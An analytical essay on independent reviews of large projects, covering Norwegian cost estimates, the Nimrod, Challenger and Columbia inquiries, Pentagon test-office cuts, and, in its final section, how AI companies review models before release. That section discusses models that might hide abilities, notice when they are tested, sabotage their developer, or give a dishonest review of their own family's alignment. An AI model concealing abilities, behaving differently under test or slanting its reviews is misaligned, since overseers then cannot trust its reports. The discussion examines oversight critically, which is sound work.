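The averages alone can't show whether the budgets got closer to the final costs. Combined with the spreads, they imply a root-mean-square error, which ignores the direction of each miss and gives extra weight to large ones. This error fell from about 25 percent to 20 percent, but the whole improvement comes from the worst of the older projects, a road that ran 70.5 percent over budget. Without it, the older figure is about 19 percent.

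In Odeck's figures, the average absolute error increased for large projects. These are road projects above 100 million kroner, many of them too small for external review, and each error is a percentage of the final cost.

| Completed | Large projects | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–1996 | 29 | +3% | 10% |
| 2000–2003 | 25 | +11% | 12% |
| 2004–2007 | 43 | −7% | 14% |

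In the last period the estimates changed from too low to too high, and the typical error grew slightly. Across all 1,045 roads, absolute error fell from 18 to 15 percent. Odeck writes that larger projects explain much of this fall, but the figures above contradict that. The fall came mainly from the small projects, which were by far the most numerous.

None of this proves that the estimators became less skilful. A P85 isn't meant to be close to the final cost, so the distance between them is a poor test of skill. A fairer test would be how often final costs exceeded the P85 and how far they were from the P50.

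### The record since the early road projects

*Evaluation of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) comes closest to that test. It examined 69 large Norwegian government projects and found that the P50 figures were quite accurate and not systematically too high or too low. The ranges around them were also reasonably well calibrated, meaning that final costs fell inside them about as often as the probabilities implied. This is a better result than the road studies suggest.

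But the width of the range didn't help identify which projects were most uncertain. Suppose 50 ordinary roads and 50 undersea tunnels each have a reserve of the same percentage, and one road and 14 tunnels exceed their P85. The estimates are well calibrated overall, because 85 of the 100 projects stay within their P85. But a minister who approved a tunnel thinking it had a 15 percent chance of going over was actually taking a 28 percent chance. Good calibration across a whole country's projects helps the finance ministry plan its spending, but it is much less useful to someone deciding on one project.

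Outside reviewers seem to consider projects more uncertain than the project teams do. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), found this consistently in reviews of defence projects from 2019 to 2025. FFI interprets the difference as reviewers taking a more conservative approach. That approach would counteract overconfidence if the teams' cost ranges were too narrow, but finding out would require comparing both sets of ranges with final costs.

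The share of Norwegian projects that keep to their budgets is fairly stable across the largest studies. SINTEF, a research institute, reported that 80 percent of the early projects had stayed within Parliament's limit. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (Welde and Klakegg, 2022) found that about 25 percent of 96 projects had gone over. In Klakegg's presentation of the same research, the average project cost 4.8 percent less than its budget and 4.4 percent more than its P50. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) extends the record to 111 projects, which finished 5 percent under budget on average.

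Only 41 percent of projects finished below their P50 targets, when half should have. About a quarter exceeded their budgets, compared with an intended share of 15 percent or slightly more, since Parliament's limit is usually a little below P85. Both the targets and the budgets therefore seem to have been somewhat optimistic, whereas Odeck and colleagues saw overestimation in roads. An average cost above the P50 is weaker evidence of optimism, because P50 is a median and a few very expensive projects can pull the average above it.

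This also implies that the ministries let most projects exceed the agency's target. They may have had good reasons, but an agency can evidently negotiate its target.

The projects kept to their budgets better than to their schedules. The 111 projects finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their cost and time targets. This is not surprising, since the review mainly checks costs, but a late road can be a serious failure for the people expecting to use it.

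All these studies look at completed projects, so they leave out the ones in most trouble now. Welde lists several that are still under way:

| Project | Size (million euros) | Cost increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogfast undersea road tunnel | 2,200 | 19% |
| Life Science Building | 1,100 | 84% |
| Sørbotn–Laukslett road | 340 | 37% |
| Viking Age Museum | 330 | 41% |

An average that counts every project equally also gives too little weight to the largest ones. An 84 percent overrun on one building would cancel out savings of 5 percent on about 17 others of the same size. The 2024 study warns about large projects still under construction, so the record will probably look worse once they are finished.

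The finance ministry runs the scheme and has funded NTNU's research programme on it since 2002. The programme employs Welde and Klakegg and paid for the study by Odeck and colleagues. Its researchers publish unflattering findings, including the table above, but they evaluate a policy of the ministry that pays them.

#### Comparisons with Sweden and Denmark

The studies of 96 and 111 projects have no control group, so they can't show how the same projects would have done without outside review. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* offers a partial substitute by comparing Norway with Sweden, which introduced its current planning model in 2013. Swedish reviews have no equivalent of the Norwegian finance ministry's control, though a project's benefits relative to its costs seem to carry more weight in Sweden. Reviews in both countries raised early cost estimates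 but did not prevent overruns or stop projects with low benefits. According to the study, Norway avoids some cost growth after approval largely by anticipating it and setting larger budgets.

This comparison is based on documents and ten interviews, so it can't show how much of Norway's record comes from larger budgets. But its explanation fits the road data, where the average difference from budget fell sharply while the typical miss did not clearly get smaller.

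Norway compares more favourably on IT projects. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025), which presents draft data, reports that 13 large Norwegian public IT projects went over budget by an average of 2 percent. Six Danish ones went over by an average of 80 percent, even though Denmark has its own compulsory project model and a council that reviews projects. The Danish average is misleading because one project overran by 402 percent, while the other five averaged about 16 percent. Projects in both countries were more than two years late on average.

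### Growth before Parliament sees the budget

A project can stay within its budget and still cost far more than ministers expected when they chose it. Suppose the cabinet chooses a tunnel over a bridge because the tunnel is estimated to cost 1 billion kroner and the bridge 1.2 billion. Engineers later work out the details, and the tunnel's estimate rises to 1.4 billion. Consultants review that figure, Parliament approves it, and the tunnel opens on budget. A study that measures overruns against the approved budget would count the tunnel as a success, even though the cabinet chose it because of a bad estimate.

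Large cost increases between the choice of concept and the final budget seem to have been common. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, a 2025 report by Welde, Aass and Haaskjold on cost control in early planning, cites a number of studies in which costs grew by tens of percent during this period. Costs grew even in projects that had passed the earlier review Norway added in 2005, in which consultants examine the alternatives before the cabinet chooses one.

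In 2017 the finance ministry required agencies to set a cost target early in detailed planning and to log every change that affected the cost. Welde and colleagues studied 20 projects under the new rules and interviewed 12 people. The estimates at the end of planning were on average only 3 percent above target. Most logged changes still increased the cost, usually because planners had come to understand the project better. The savings came mainly from deliberate cuts to scope or changes of design.

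That is promising, although it shows that two estimates agreed, not that an estimate matched the final cost. Agencies also set the target some time after the cabinet has chosen a concept, so costs can grow before anyone starts measuring. Welde and colleagues did not check whether the cuts made the projects less useful, and a road agency could meet its target by building a shorter road.

The early review may matter more for decisions than the later one. By early 2025, consultants had reviewed 128 concepts, and Norway's government had rejected or shelved 71 of them. After the final cost review, it had rejected or shelved only 29 of 237 projects. Ministers might have rejected many of the weak concepts without a review, and some of the shelved ones may return. Still, a warning is more likely to stop a project when little money has been spent on it. Welde considers Norway poor at selecting the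 projects with the greatest benefits, and politicians can bypass the process for projects they want.

### Reference class forecasting and optimism uplifts

Consultants who examine a road's design may still share the designers' assumptions. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster starts with the results of similar past projects and assumes that the new one will turn out much like them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend this as a remedy for optimism because nobody has to imagine everything that could go wrong. The final costs of past tunnels, for example, already include the cost of any bad rock, strikes and design changes.

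Take a tunnel with a sponsor's estimate of £200 million and ten earlier tunnels, whose costs differed from the sponsors' estimates by these percentages:

−5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 30, 40, 60, 100

Half of the ten projects had overruns of 15 percent or less. The median overrun, midway between 15 and 25 percent, is 20 percent, and adding that to the £200 million estimate gives a P50 of £240 million. Eight of the ten had overruns of 40 percent or less, so a government that wanted an 80 percent chance of staying within budget would set aside £280 million. To copy Norway's arrangement, it could give the builders £240 million and keep the other £40 million itself.

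The forecaster chooses which past projects to include, and that choice can change the estimate a great deal. A sponsor could argue that the two worst tunnels had unusual geology and don't belong in the list. Without them, the median overrun falls to 12.5 percent and the P50 to £225 million. The right uplift also depends on the type of project. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun ranges from 1 percent for solar power to 238 percent for nuclear waste storage. A forecaster with no similar past projects, as with a new kind of AI model, can't use the method in this form.

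In 2002 the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald measured optimism bias in large public projects for the British Treasury. Odeck and colleagues report that it studied 50 projects and found cost increases of 24 to 36 percent. The Treasury then told officials to add an allowance for optimism, known as an uplift, to the estimates in their business cases. The allowance depends on the type of project, and officials can reduce it if they show that they have dealt with particular risks. This makes sense when the risks really have shrunk, but it also lets an optimistic sponsor argue for too small an allowance.

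#### Evidence from Denmark and Australia

Denmark introduced a similar system for transport projects in 2006 or 2007. Officials add a fixed reserve of 50 percent at the early stage and 30 percent at the final one, or 15 percent for roads. Svejvig gives draft figures comparing costs with the approved budget for projects before and after the change.

| | Roads before | Roads after | Railways before | Railways after |
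| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 8 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Over budget | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average difference from budget | +4% | −42% | −8% | −24% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 20 points | 12 points | 22 points | 22 points |

Overruns nearly disappeared, but the road budgets became far less accurate. Every later road finished under budget, by 42 percent on average. The averages and spread for the older roads imply an average error, in either direction, of about 20 percent at most, so the average error at least doubled. On the railways, the average fell by 16 points and the spread stayed the same, as you would expect if officials had simply added money to every budget.

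A 15 or 30 percent reserve alone can't explain the road result. Adding 30 percent to the older road budgets would have turned a 4 percent overrun into a 20 percent underrun, only about half the actual underrun. Construction may have been unusually cheap when many of these roads were built, or the road authority may have raised its own estimates as well. Denmark also introduced compulsory outside reviews for projects above 250 million Danish kroner, so the reserve was not the only change. Svejvig warns that the data are very early and need much more checking.

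An Australian road authority got a similar result with a hybrid method based partly on past projects. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?* compares the authority's estimates with those for other construction projects that had a fixed reserve. Projects with hybrid estimates were more likely to come in under budget, but the errors were about as widely spread in both groups. Estimates for a group of water projects, made by assessing each risk individually, were more accurate than the hybrid ones, possibly because pipes and treatment plants are easier to predict than roads.

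Like any flat reserve, a standard uplift doesn't help anyone choose between two tunnels. It can improve the choice between a tunnel and a solar farm, which have different uplifts, or the decision whether to build a tunnel at all.

Reserves that are too large also tie up money that could be spent elsewhere. Rigsrevisionen's *Time consumption and finances in state construction and infrastructure projects* (2025), a report by Denmark's national auditors, examined the final costs of 101 projects. About 20 percent went over budget, by a total of 4.8 billion Danish kroner, and a single university building accounted for more than three-quarters of that. About 40 percent finished under budget, by a total of 8 billion, and ten projects were at least 30 percent under. Some of this was probably due to good management, but with better estimates the government could have spent part of the 8 billion earlier.

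### Sponsors who know the uplift

A sponsor who knows that officials will add 40 percent can lower the estimate to offset it. If the sponsor submits £143 million for a £200 million tunnel, the business case will show about £200 million after the uplift. A sponsor who honestly submits £200 million for an identical tunnel will have it listed at £280 million and may lose the funding to the first. In that case the uplift has made the choice worse, because the two tunnels would have looked the same under honest estimates.

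Officials could update the reference class as projects finish. If the £143 million tunnel ends up costing £280 million, its 96 percent overrun goes into the records and raises the uplift for later tunnels. But that takes years, and the higher uplift applies to honest sponsors too.

Sponsors don't always seem to behave this way. If the Danish road and rail authorities had lowered their starting estimates enough to cancel the reserve, their projects would not have finished 42 and 24 percent under budget, respectively. Odeck and colleagues suspect the Norwegian road authority of inflating its estimates to avoid overruns. An agency has good reason to ask for too much when it is confident of approval and expects criticism for overspending, and too little when it is competing for approval. The same agency may do both at different stages. This could partly explain why Norwegian estimates grew so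 much between the choice of concept and the final budget, although not yet knowing the details of an unfinished design would have the same effect.

An uplift is therefore safest when the sponsor doesn't control the estimate it is applied to. Norway's consultants can check whether the road authority has left out a bridge or assumed an implausibly low price for concrete. An estimator can also start from what past tunnels cost per kilometre, so that a low figure from the sponsor doesn't affect the estimate. Both approaches require someone who knows the project well enough to judge which past projects it resembles and what the sponsor has omitted, and a standard percentage was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

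## Investigations of independent reviews that failed

Records of cost estimates show how often reviewers were right, but little of what people said to each other before a project went ahead. When a safety review fails and people die, a government often sets up an inquiry that can read the documents and question everyone involved. Safety decisions also leave less room for compromise than cost decisions, where a minister who doubts an estimate can add a reserve. A manager who doubts that an aircraft is safe has to either let it fly or ground it.

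### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulations had required one for every military aircraft since 2002.

The aerospace company BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the main dangers. The safety case had been the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been in the aircraft for years.

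BAE left many hazards unresolved and did not tell the ministry how many. QinetiQ did not properly check BAE's conclusions. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. The team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and it rated one of them, a fire around the aircraft's hot-air pipes, "Tolerable". It had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ's presence may have made it look as if somebody was auditing it.

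Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to a passage of the inquiry report quoted by the news site Bruxelles2 (2009). That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fault with a 2 percent chance each year of destroying one of the fleet's aircraft would still have a 55 percent chance of destroying none in 30 years. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which was a more specific warning.

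A rule against signing off a safety case with unresolved hazards would have forced BAE to reveal how many there were, but the project team could have complied by rating them all "Tolerable". A better safeguard would have been an auditor from outside the team who had to examine an aircraft and agree to each rating. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) blamed the fire on fuel leaking onto an exposed hot pipe, which an auditor looking for fire hazards might well have noticed. But BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

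The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including one to create an airworthiness authority independent of the project teams. QinetiQ commissioned its own review of how to keep its safety work independent and, according to GovConWire (2010), created the post of group safety director as a result.

### Challenger

Before every space shuttle launch, contractors certified their parts in writing, NASA's project managers endorsed the certificates, and the results went up through two more levels of management. For the launch of Challenger in January 1986, these reviews produced several inches of paper with no mention of a problem with the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. One of those joints failed soon after launch, and all seven crew members died.

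People at lower levels of NASA knew about the problem with the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a flight returned with a damaged O-ring in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for the Challenger launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

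The day before the launch, forecasters expected it to be about −3 °C at launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would harden and seal too slowly. On the coldest previous flight, with the O-rings at 12 °C, a lot of soot had got past the first seal. The engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the O-rings colder than that.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the contractor's advice not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol could therefore stop the launch by keeping to that advice. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against a launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told the head of engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four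 managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening the engineers were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible, since five of the seals had held even on the day of the accident. A manager who required proof of failure would approve a launch even if the evidence suggested a 20 percent chance of disaster, although the usual requirement to prove safety would have stopped it.

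NASA was also Thiokol's customer, which made it harder for the company to stand by unwelcome advice. Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure. Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, but Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed.

The most useful safeguard would probably have been a way for Thiokol's engineers to speak directly to the officials who approved the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to pass on the engineers' concerns, although his deputy had recommended doing so. The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that those officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. A fixed temperature limit could also have stopped the launch, but only if the booster manager had been unable to waive it.

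### Columbia

During the launch of another shuttle, Columbia, in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven crew members died. NASA's design rules didn't allow the tank to shed foam, but foam came off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers came to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

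Under NASA's rules, once managers classed a problem as an "in-flight anomaly", somebody had to fix it or prove it harmless before the next launch. The first known loss of foam from the part of the tank that later caused the Columbia disaster was in 1983. NASA closed that anomaly because technicians had repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles, but nobody had corrected the cause of the foam loss. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, while another decided that the foam was not a safety issue.

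Foam came off the same part in October 2002, two shuttle flights before Columbia's last. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an anomaly, but the board of managers that decided such matters refused. It told the fuel tank project to find the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. Managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. They were under pressure to complete part of the International Space Station on time.

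NASA knew of four earlier losses from this part of the tank, and the shuttle had returned safely each time. That record should not have reassured anyone, because even if each such loss had a 10 percent chance of destroying a shuttle, all four flights would still return safely about two times in three.

When engineers saw film of the foam hitting Columbia, some wanted military satellites to photograph the wing. The board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that the leader of the mission management team had not known about any of the requests. A senior official at NASA headquarters had also turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency.

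The anomaly rule could have delayed Columbia's launch if someone without responsibility for the schedule had decided which problems it covered. During the flight, engineers needed the authority to order photographs themselves. It is less clear that photographs would have saved the crew. Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress they might not have changed the outcome, but the board's final report described a rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home. Managers had little reason to look for damage because they had assumed that nothing could be done about it.

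### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

A review can also end up with too few staff to do it properly. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the services that want the weapons.

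In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the authorised number had risen to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, found that the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years.

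The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut, and would have nearly four after it, with 173 programmes and 45 posts. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of oversight. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee a programme, and the staff shortage could have influenced those decisions.

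Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, work in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office lost influence too. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), but lower-ranking staff now did those jobs alongside their own.

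In his order, Hegseth said the office had redundant and non-essential functions, and projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November he argued more broadly for speed, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Council on Foreign Relations published an article that supported this approach and criticised the existing system as slow, bureaucratic and focused on minor requirements. It quoted Hegseth as saying that troops are better off with an "85 percent solution" than with a perfect weapon that never arrives.

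The argument has some force, because a weapon still in development protects nobody. It supports fielding imperfect weapons, but troops still need to know what the imperfections are. Suppose a new radar jammer works against 85 percent of enemy radars. Pilots can plan around the other 15 percent if testers have identified them. Otherwise, some pilots will fly towards a radar they wrongly think they can jam. Staff warned GAO about "undocumented operational shortfalls" of this kind.

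These warnings came from people who had lost colleagues and had more work to do. GAO had not confirmed that any weapon had reached troops with a hidden fault, but the Pentagon had not shown that the cuts were harmless either. Congress had ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes, which follow a faster route that avoids the cost estimate required for major programmes. Staff feared that the services would also use this route to avoid tests. If they do, growth in middle-tier programmes could further weaken oversight even without another staff cut.

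#### The end of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News reported that readers now needed a Defense Department access card to see the collection. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to assemble detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. Two Democratic lawmakers objected in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), pointing out that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report.

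Removing the links did little to keep the old reports secret. POGO, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of the Pentagon, found on 17 August that many of them were still available at their old web addresses, and put copies on its own site. The security argument is stronger for future reports, which foreign governments won't already have. But without public reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the office is still catching faults, or whether the services act on its warnings.

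### How reviews fail

These cases involve at least five distinct failures, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Failure | Example | Possible safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers depend on the sponsor | Thiokol had to give its customer unwelcome advice | Somebody outside the project appoints and pays the reviewers |
| People withhold evidence | BAE did not reveal how many Nimrod hazards were unresolved | Reviewers can examine the original records and question staff directly |
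| Warnings have no force | NASA managers kept flying after analysts asked them to treat lost foam as an anomaly | Work stops until someone outside the project accepts the answer to a warning |
| Review becomes paperwork | The Nimrod team signed off reports it had not read carefully | Reviewers check some of the claims against the system itself |
| Reviewers lose capacity | The Pentagon's test office lost most of its civilian posts | The law protects the reviewers' staff and budget |

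The officials who approved Challenger's launch already had the power to stop it, so giving them more would not have helped. They needed information that their subordinates had kept from them. The Nimrod team had BAE's reports, but it treated approval as a formality and didn't read them carefully, so better access to documents would have made no difference.

A reviewer's independence also depends on who controls its resources. The Pentagon's test director doesn't work for the Army, Navy or Air Force, but the Secretary of Defense can still shrink the office. Congress tried to limit this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. That could protect the office's capacity, though someone still has to decide how much money is enough.

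A reviewer can also have independence, evidence and staff and still have little influence. The Pentagon's cost analysts had all three, but their warnings seldom led officials to budget at the independent estimate.

### Hindsight and successful reviews

Accident inquiries mostly examine reviews that failed, so they can't show what share of reviews work or how many accidents reviewers prevent. If an auditor had noticed the Nimrod's exposed pipe and engineers had covered it, the aircraft would have landed as usual and nobody would have investigated. McNicol and colleagues, by contrast, could count the Pentagon cost analysts' successes as well as their failures.

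Investigations of failures also make ignored warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose engineers seriously object to 20 out of 100 launches, and two of those 20 end in disaster. An inquiry into either disaster would find that managers had ignored a warning, but the other 18 launches would have gone safely despite the objections. Stopping all 20 might still be right when lives are at stake, but the decision would be much harder than the inquiry report made it seem.

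Thiokol's engineers had a stronger case than that, but their evidence was less clear than it looks now. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger of a cold launch, he said he couldn't. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 24 °C. Boisjoly correctly replied that much more soot had got past on the colder flight, but this meant the argument depended heavily on a comparison of two flights. The engineers had also accepted some O-ring damage in warmer weather, and all six flights for which Mulloy had waived the launch constraint had returned safely.

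The Columbia board itself almost drew too strong a conclusion from hindsight. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the critical part of the tank were on Columbia flights, so at first NASA seemed to have missed an obvious trend. The board then realised that Columbia had carried a suitable camera more often than most of the other shuttles, and concluded that the pattern probably came from missing photographs of the other shuttles' flights.

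Cameras may not fully explain why Columbia had a higher rate of recorded foam loss. The losses occurred on 5 of Columbia's 26 photographed flights and on 2 of the other shuttles' 47. If all the shuttles were equally likely to lose foam, the chance of Columbia having at least five of the seven losses would be about one in twenty. NASA's managers could not have seen this pattern before the accident because they knew of only four losses then, two on Columbia and two on other shuttles.

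## How AI companies review a model before release

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release one, whereas Norway's Parliament decides whether a large road gets funded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets out the checks a model must pass before release. They also report test results for individual models, often in a document called a system card. Outsiders can learn from these documents who is supposed to test a model, who can object and who decides, but not how carefully staff carry out these steps.

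### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the stages in detail.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
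| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | |
| Internal use | Employees, for real work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model |
| Public release | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

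To test alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend, OpenAI replays records of its staff's earlier programming work and looks at what the new model does in the same situations. Before a public release, it also reviews the alerts that its monitoring raised while employees were using the model. A road agency can't run a similar staff trial, because it has to request the budget before there is a road to use.

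However, internal use is already risky, because the model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a big change in risk. A company that concentrates its scrutiny on the public release could give too little to the earlier decision to allow internal use.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group's position is much like that of the Pentagon's cost analysts, whose advice officials had to hear but could ignore. According to the Japanese account, the group "may" examine the decision at each stage, so it doesn't necessarily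 see every decision.

The board committee may have more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticizes OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The committee's only duty is to OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone, and it is not supposed to weigh shareholders' profits. But problems also need to reach the committee, and in the Challenger case they did not reach the officials who approved the launch.

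The amount of review depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company judged for the first time that one of its models met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An optimistic judgement that a model falls just short of a threshold therefore makes the model look safer and also reduces the protection it gets.

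OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases, the kind of structured argument that failed on the Nimrod. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In the November document, OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. That rule is right, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

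### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an argument about its risks roughly every six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out the procedures for these risk reports and for outside review of them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

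The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment the company already knows about. This is effectively a safety case, and dividing it into separate claims helps critics challenge one without disputing the rest.

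The August report assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. A model released between two reports still gets a system card, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in November. Anthropic also has a process for reviewing models before its own staff start using them.

Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of carrying out the policy) made the final decision on a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the management that helps choose Anthropic's board. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it regular briefings and the power to request outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers the company selects, but not a veto over a release.

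Anthropic can also hold models back on its own initiative. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The pause shows that Anthropic was willing to do this once, at some commercial cost. But unless someone outside the company can require a pause, no outsider can stop it from ending this one too early.

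Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses safety cases. Under the September 2025 version, the company must write one before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", for example in cyberattacks, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. That version extended the review to large internal uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that companies commonly say in their policies that they intend to set up internal and external oversight. This leaves them plenty of room to choose who oversees them.

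### Critics inside the companies

None of the three companies appears to have published a procedure for holding a pre-mortem before a release. Staff may hold pre-mortems privately, as Miller and Rosenblum did in government.

The closest thing to a murder board is a separate internal review of the risk assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report, and the company published their review under their names. Anthropic also internally reviewed a later report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft of this review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated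 R&D" section*.

Unlike devil's advocates, Ziegler and Hubinger were free to agree with the report, which makes any objection from them more informative. But they worked for the same company as the people they were reviewing, and it is hard to embarrass a colleague in a published review.

The August risk report lists ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong. For instance, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or might more often realise they are being tested. A pre-mortem would probably raise some of the same points, but people who write an argument tend to list weaknesses they have already accepted. A pre-mortem could also include colleagues who did not write the report.

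Anthropic also published Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer has no career to protect and can read 186 pages without tiring. But Claude belongs to the family of models whose honesty is in question. If it were hiding something, Anthropic would especially need a reliable review, and Claude's would be least reliable in that case.

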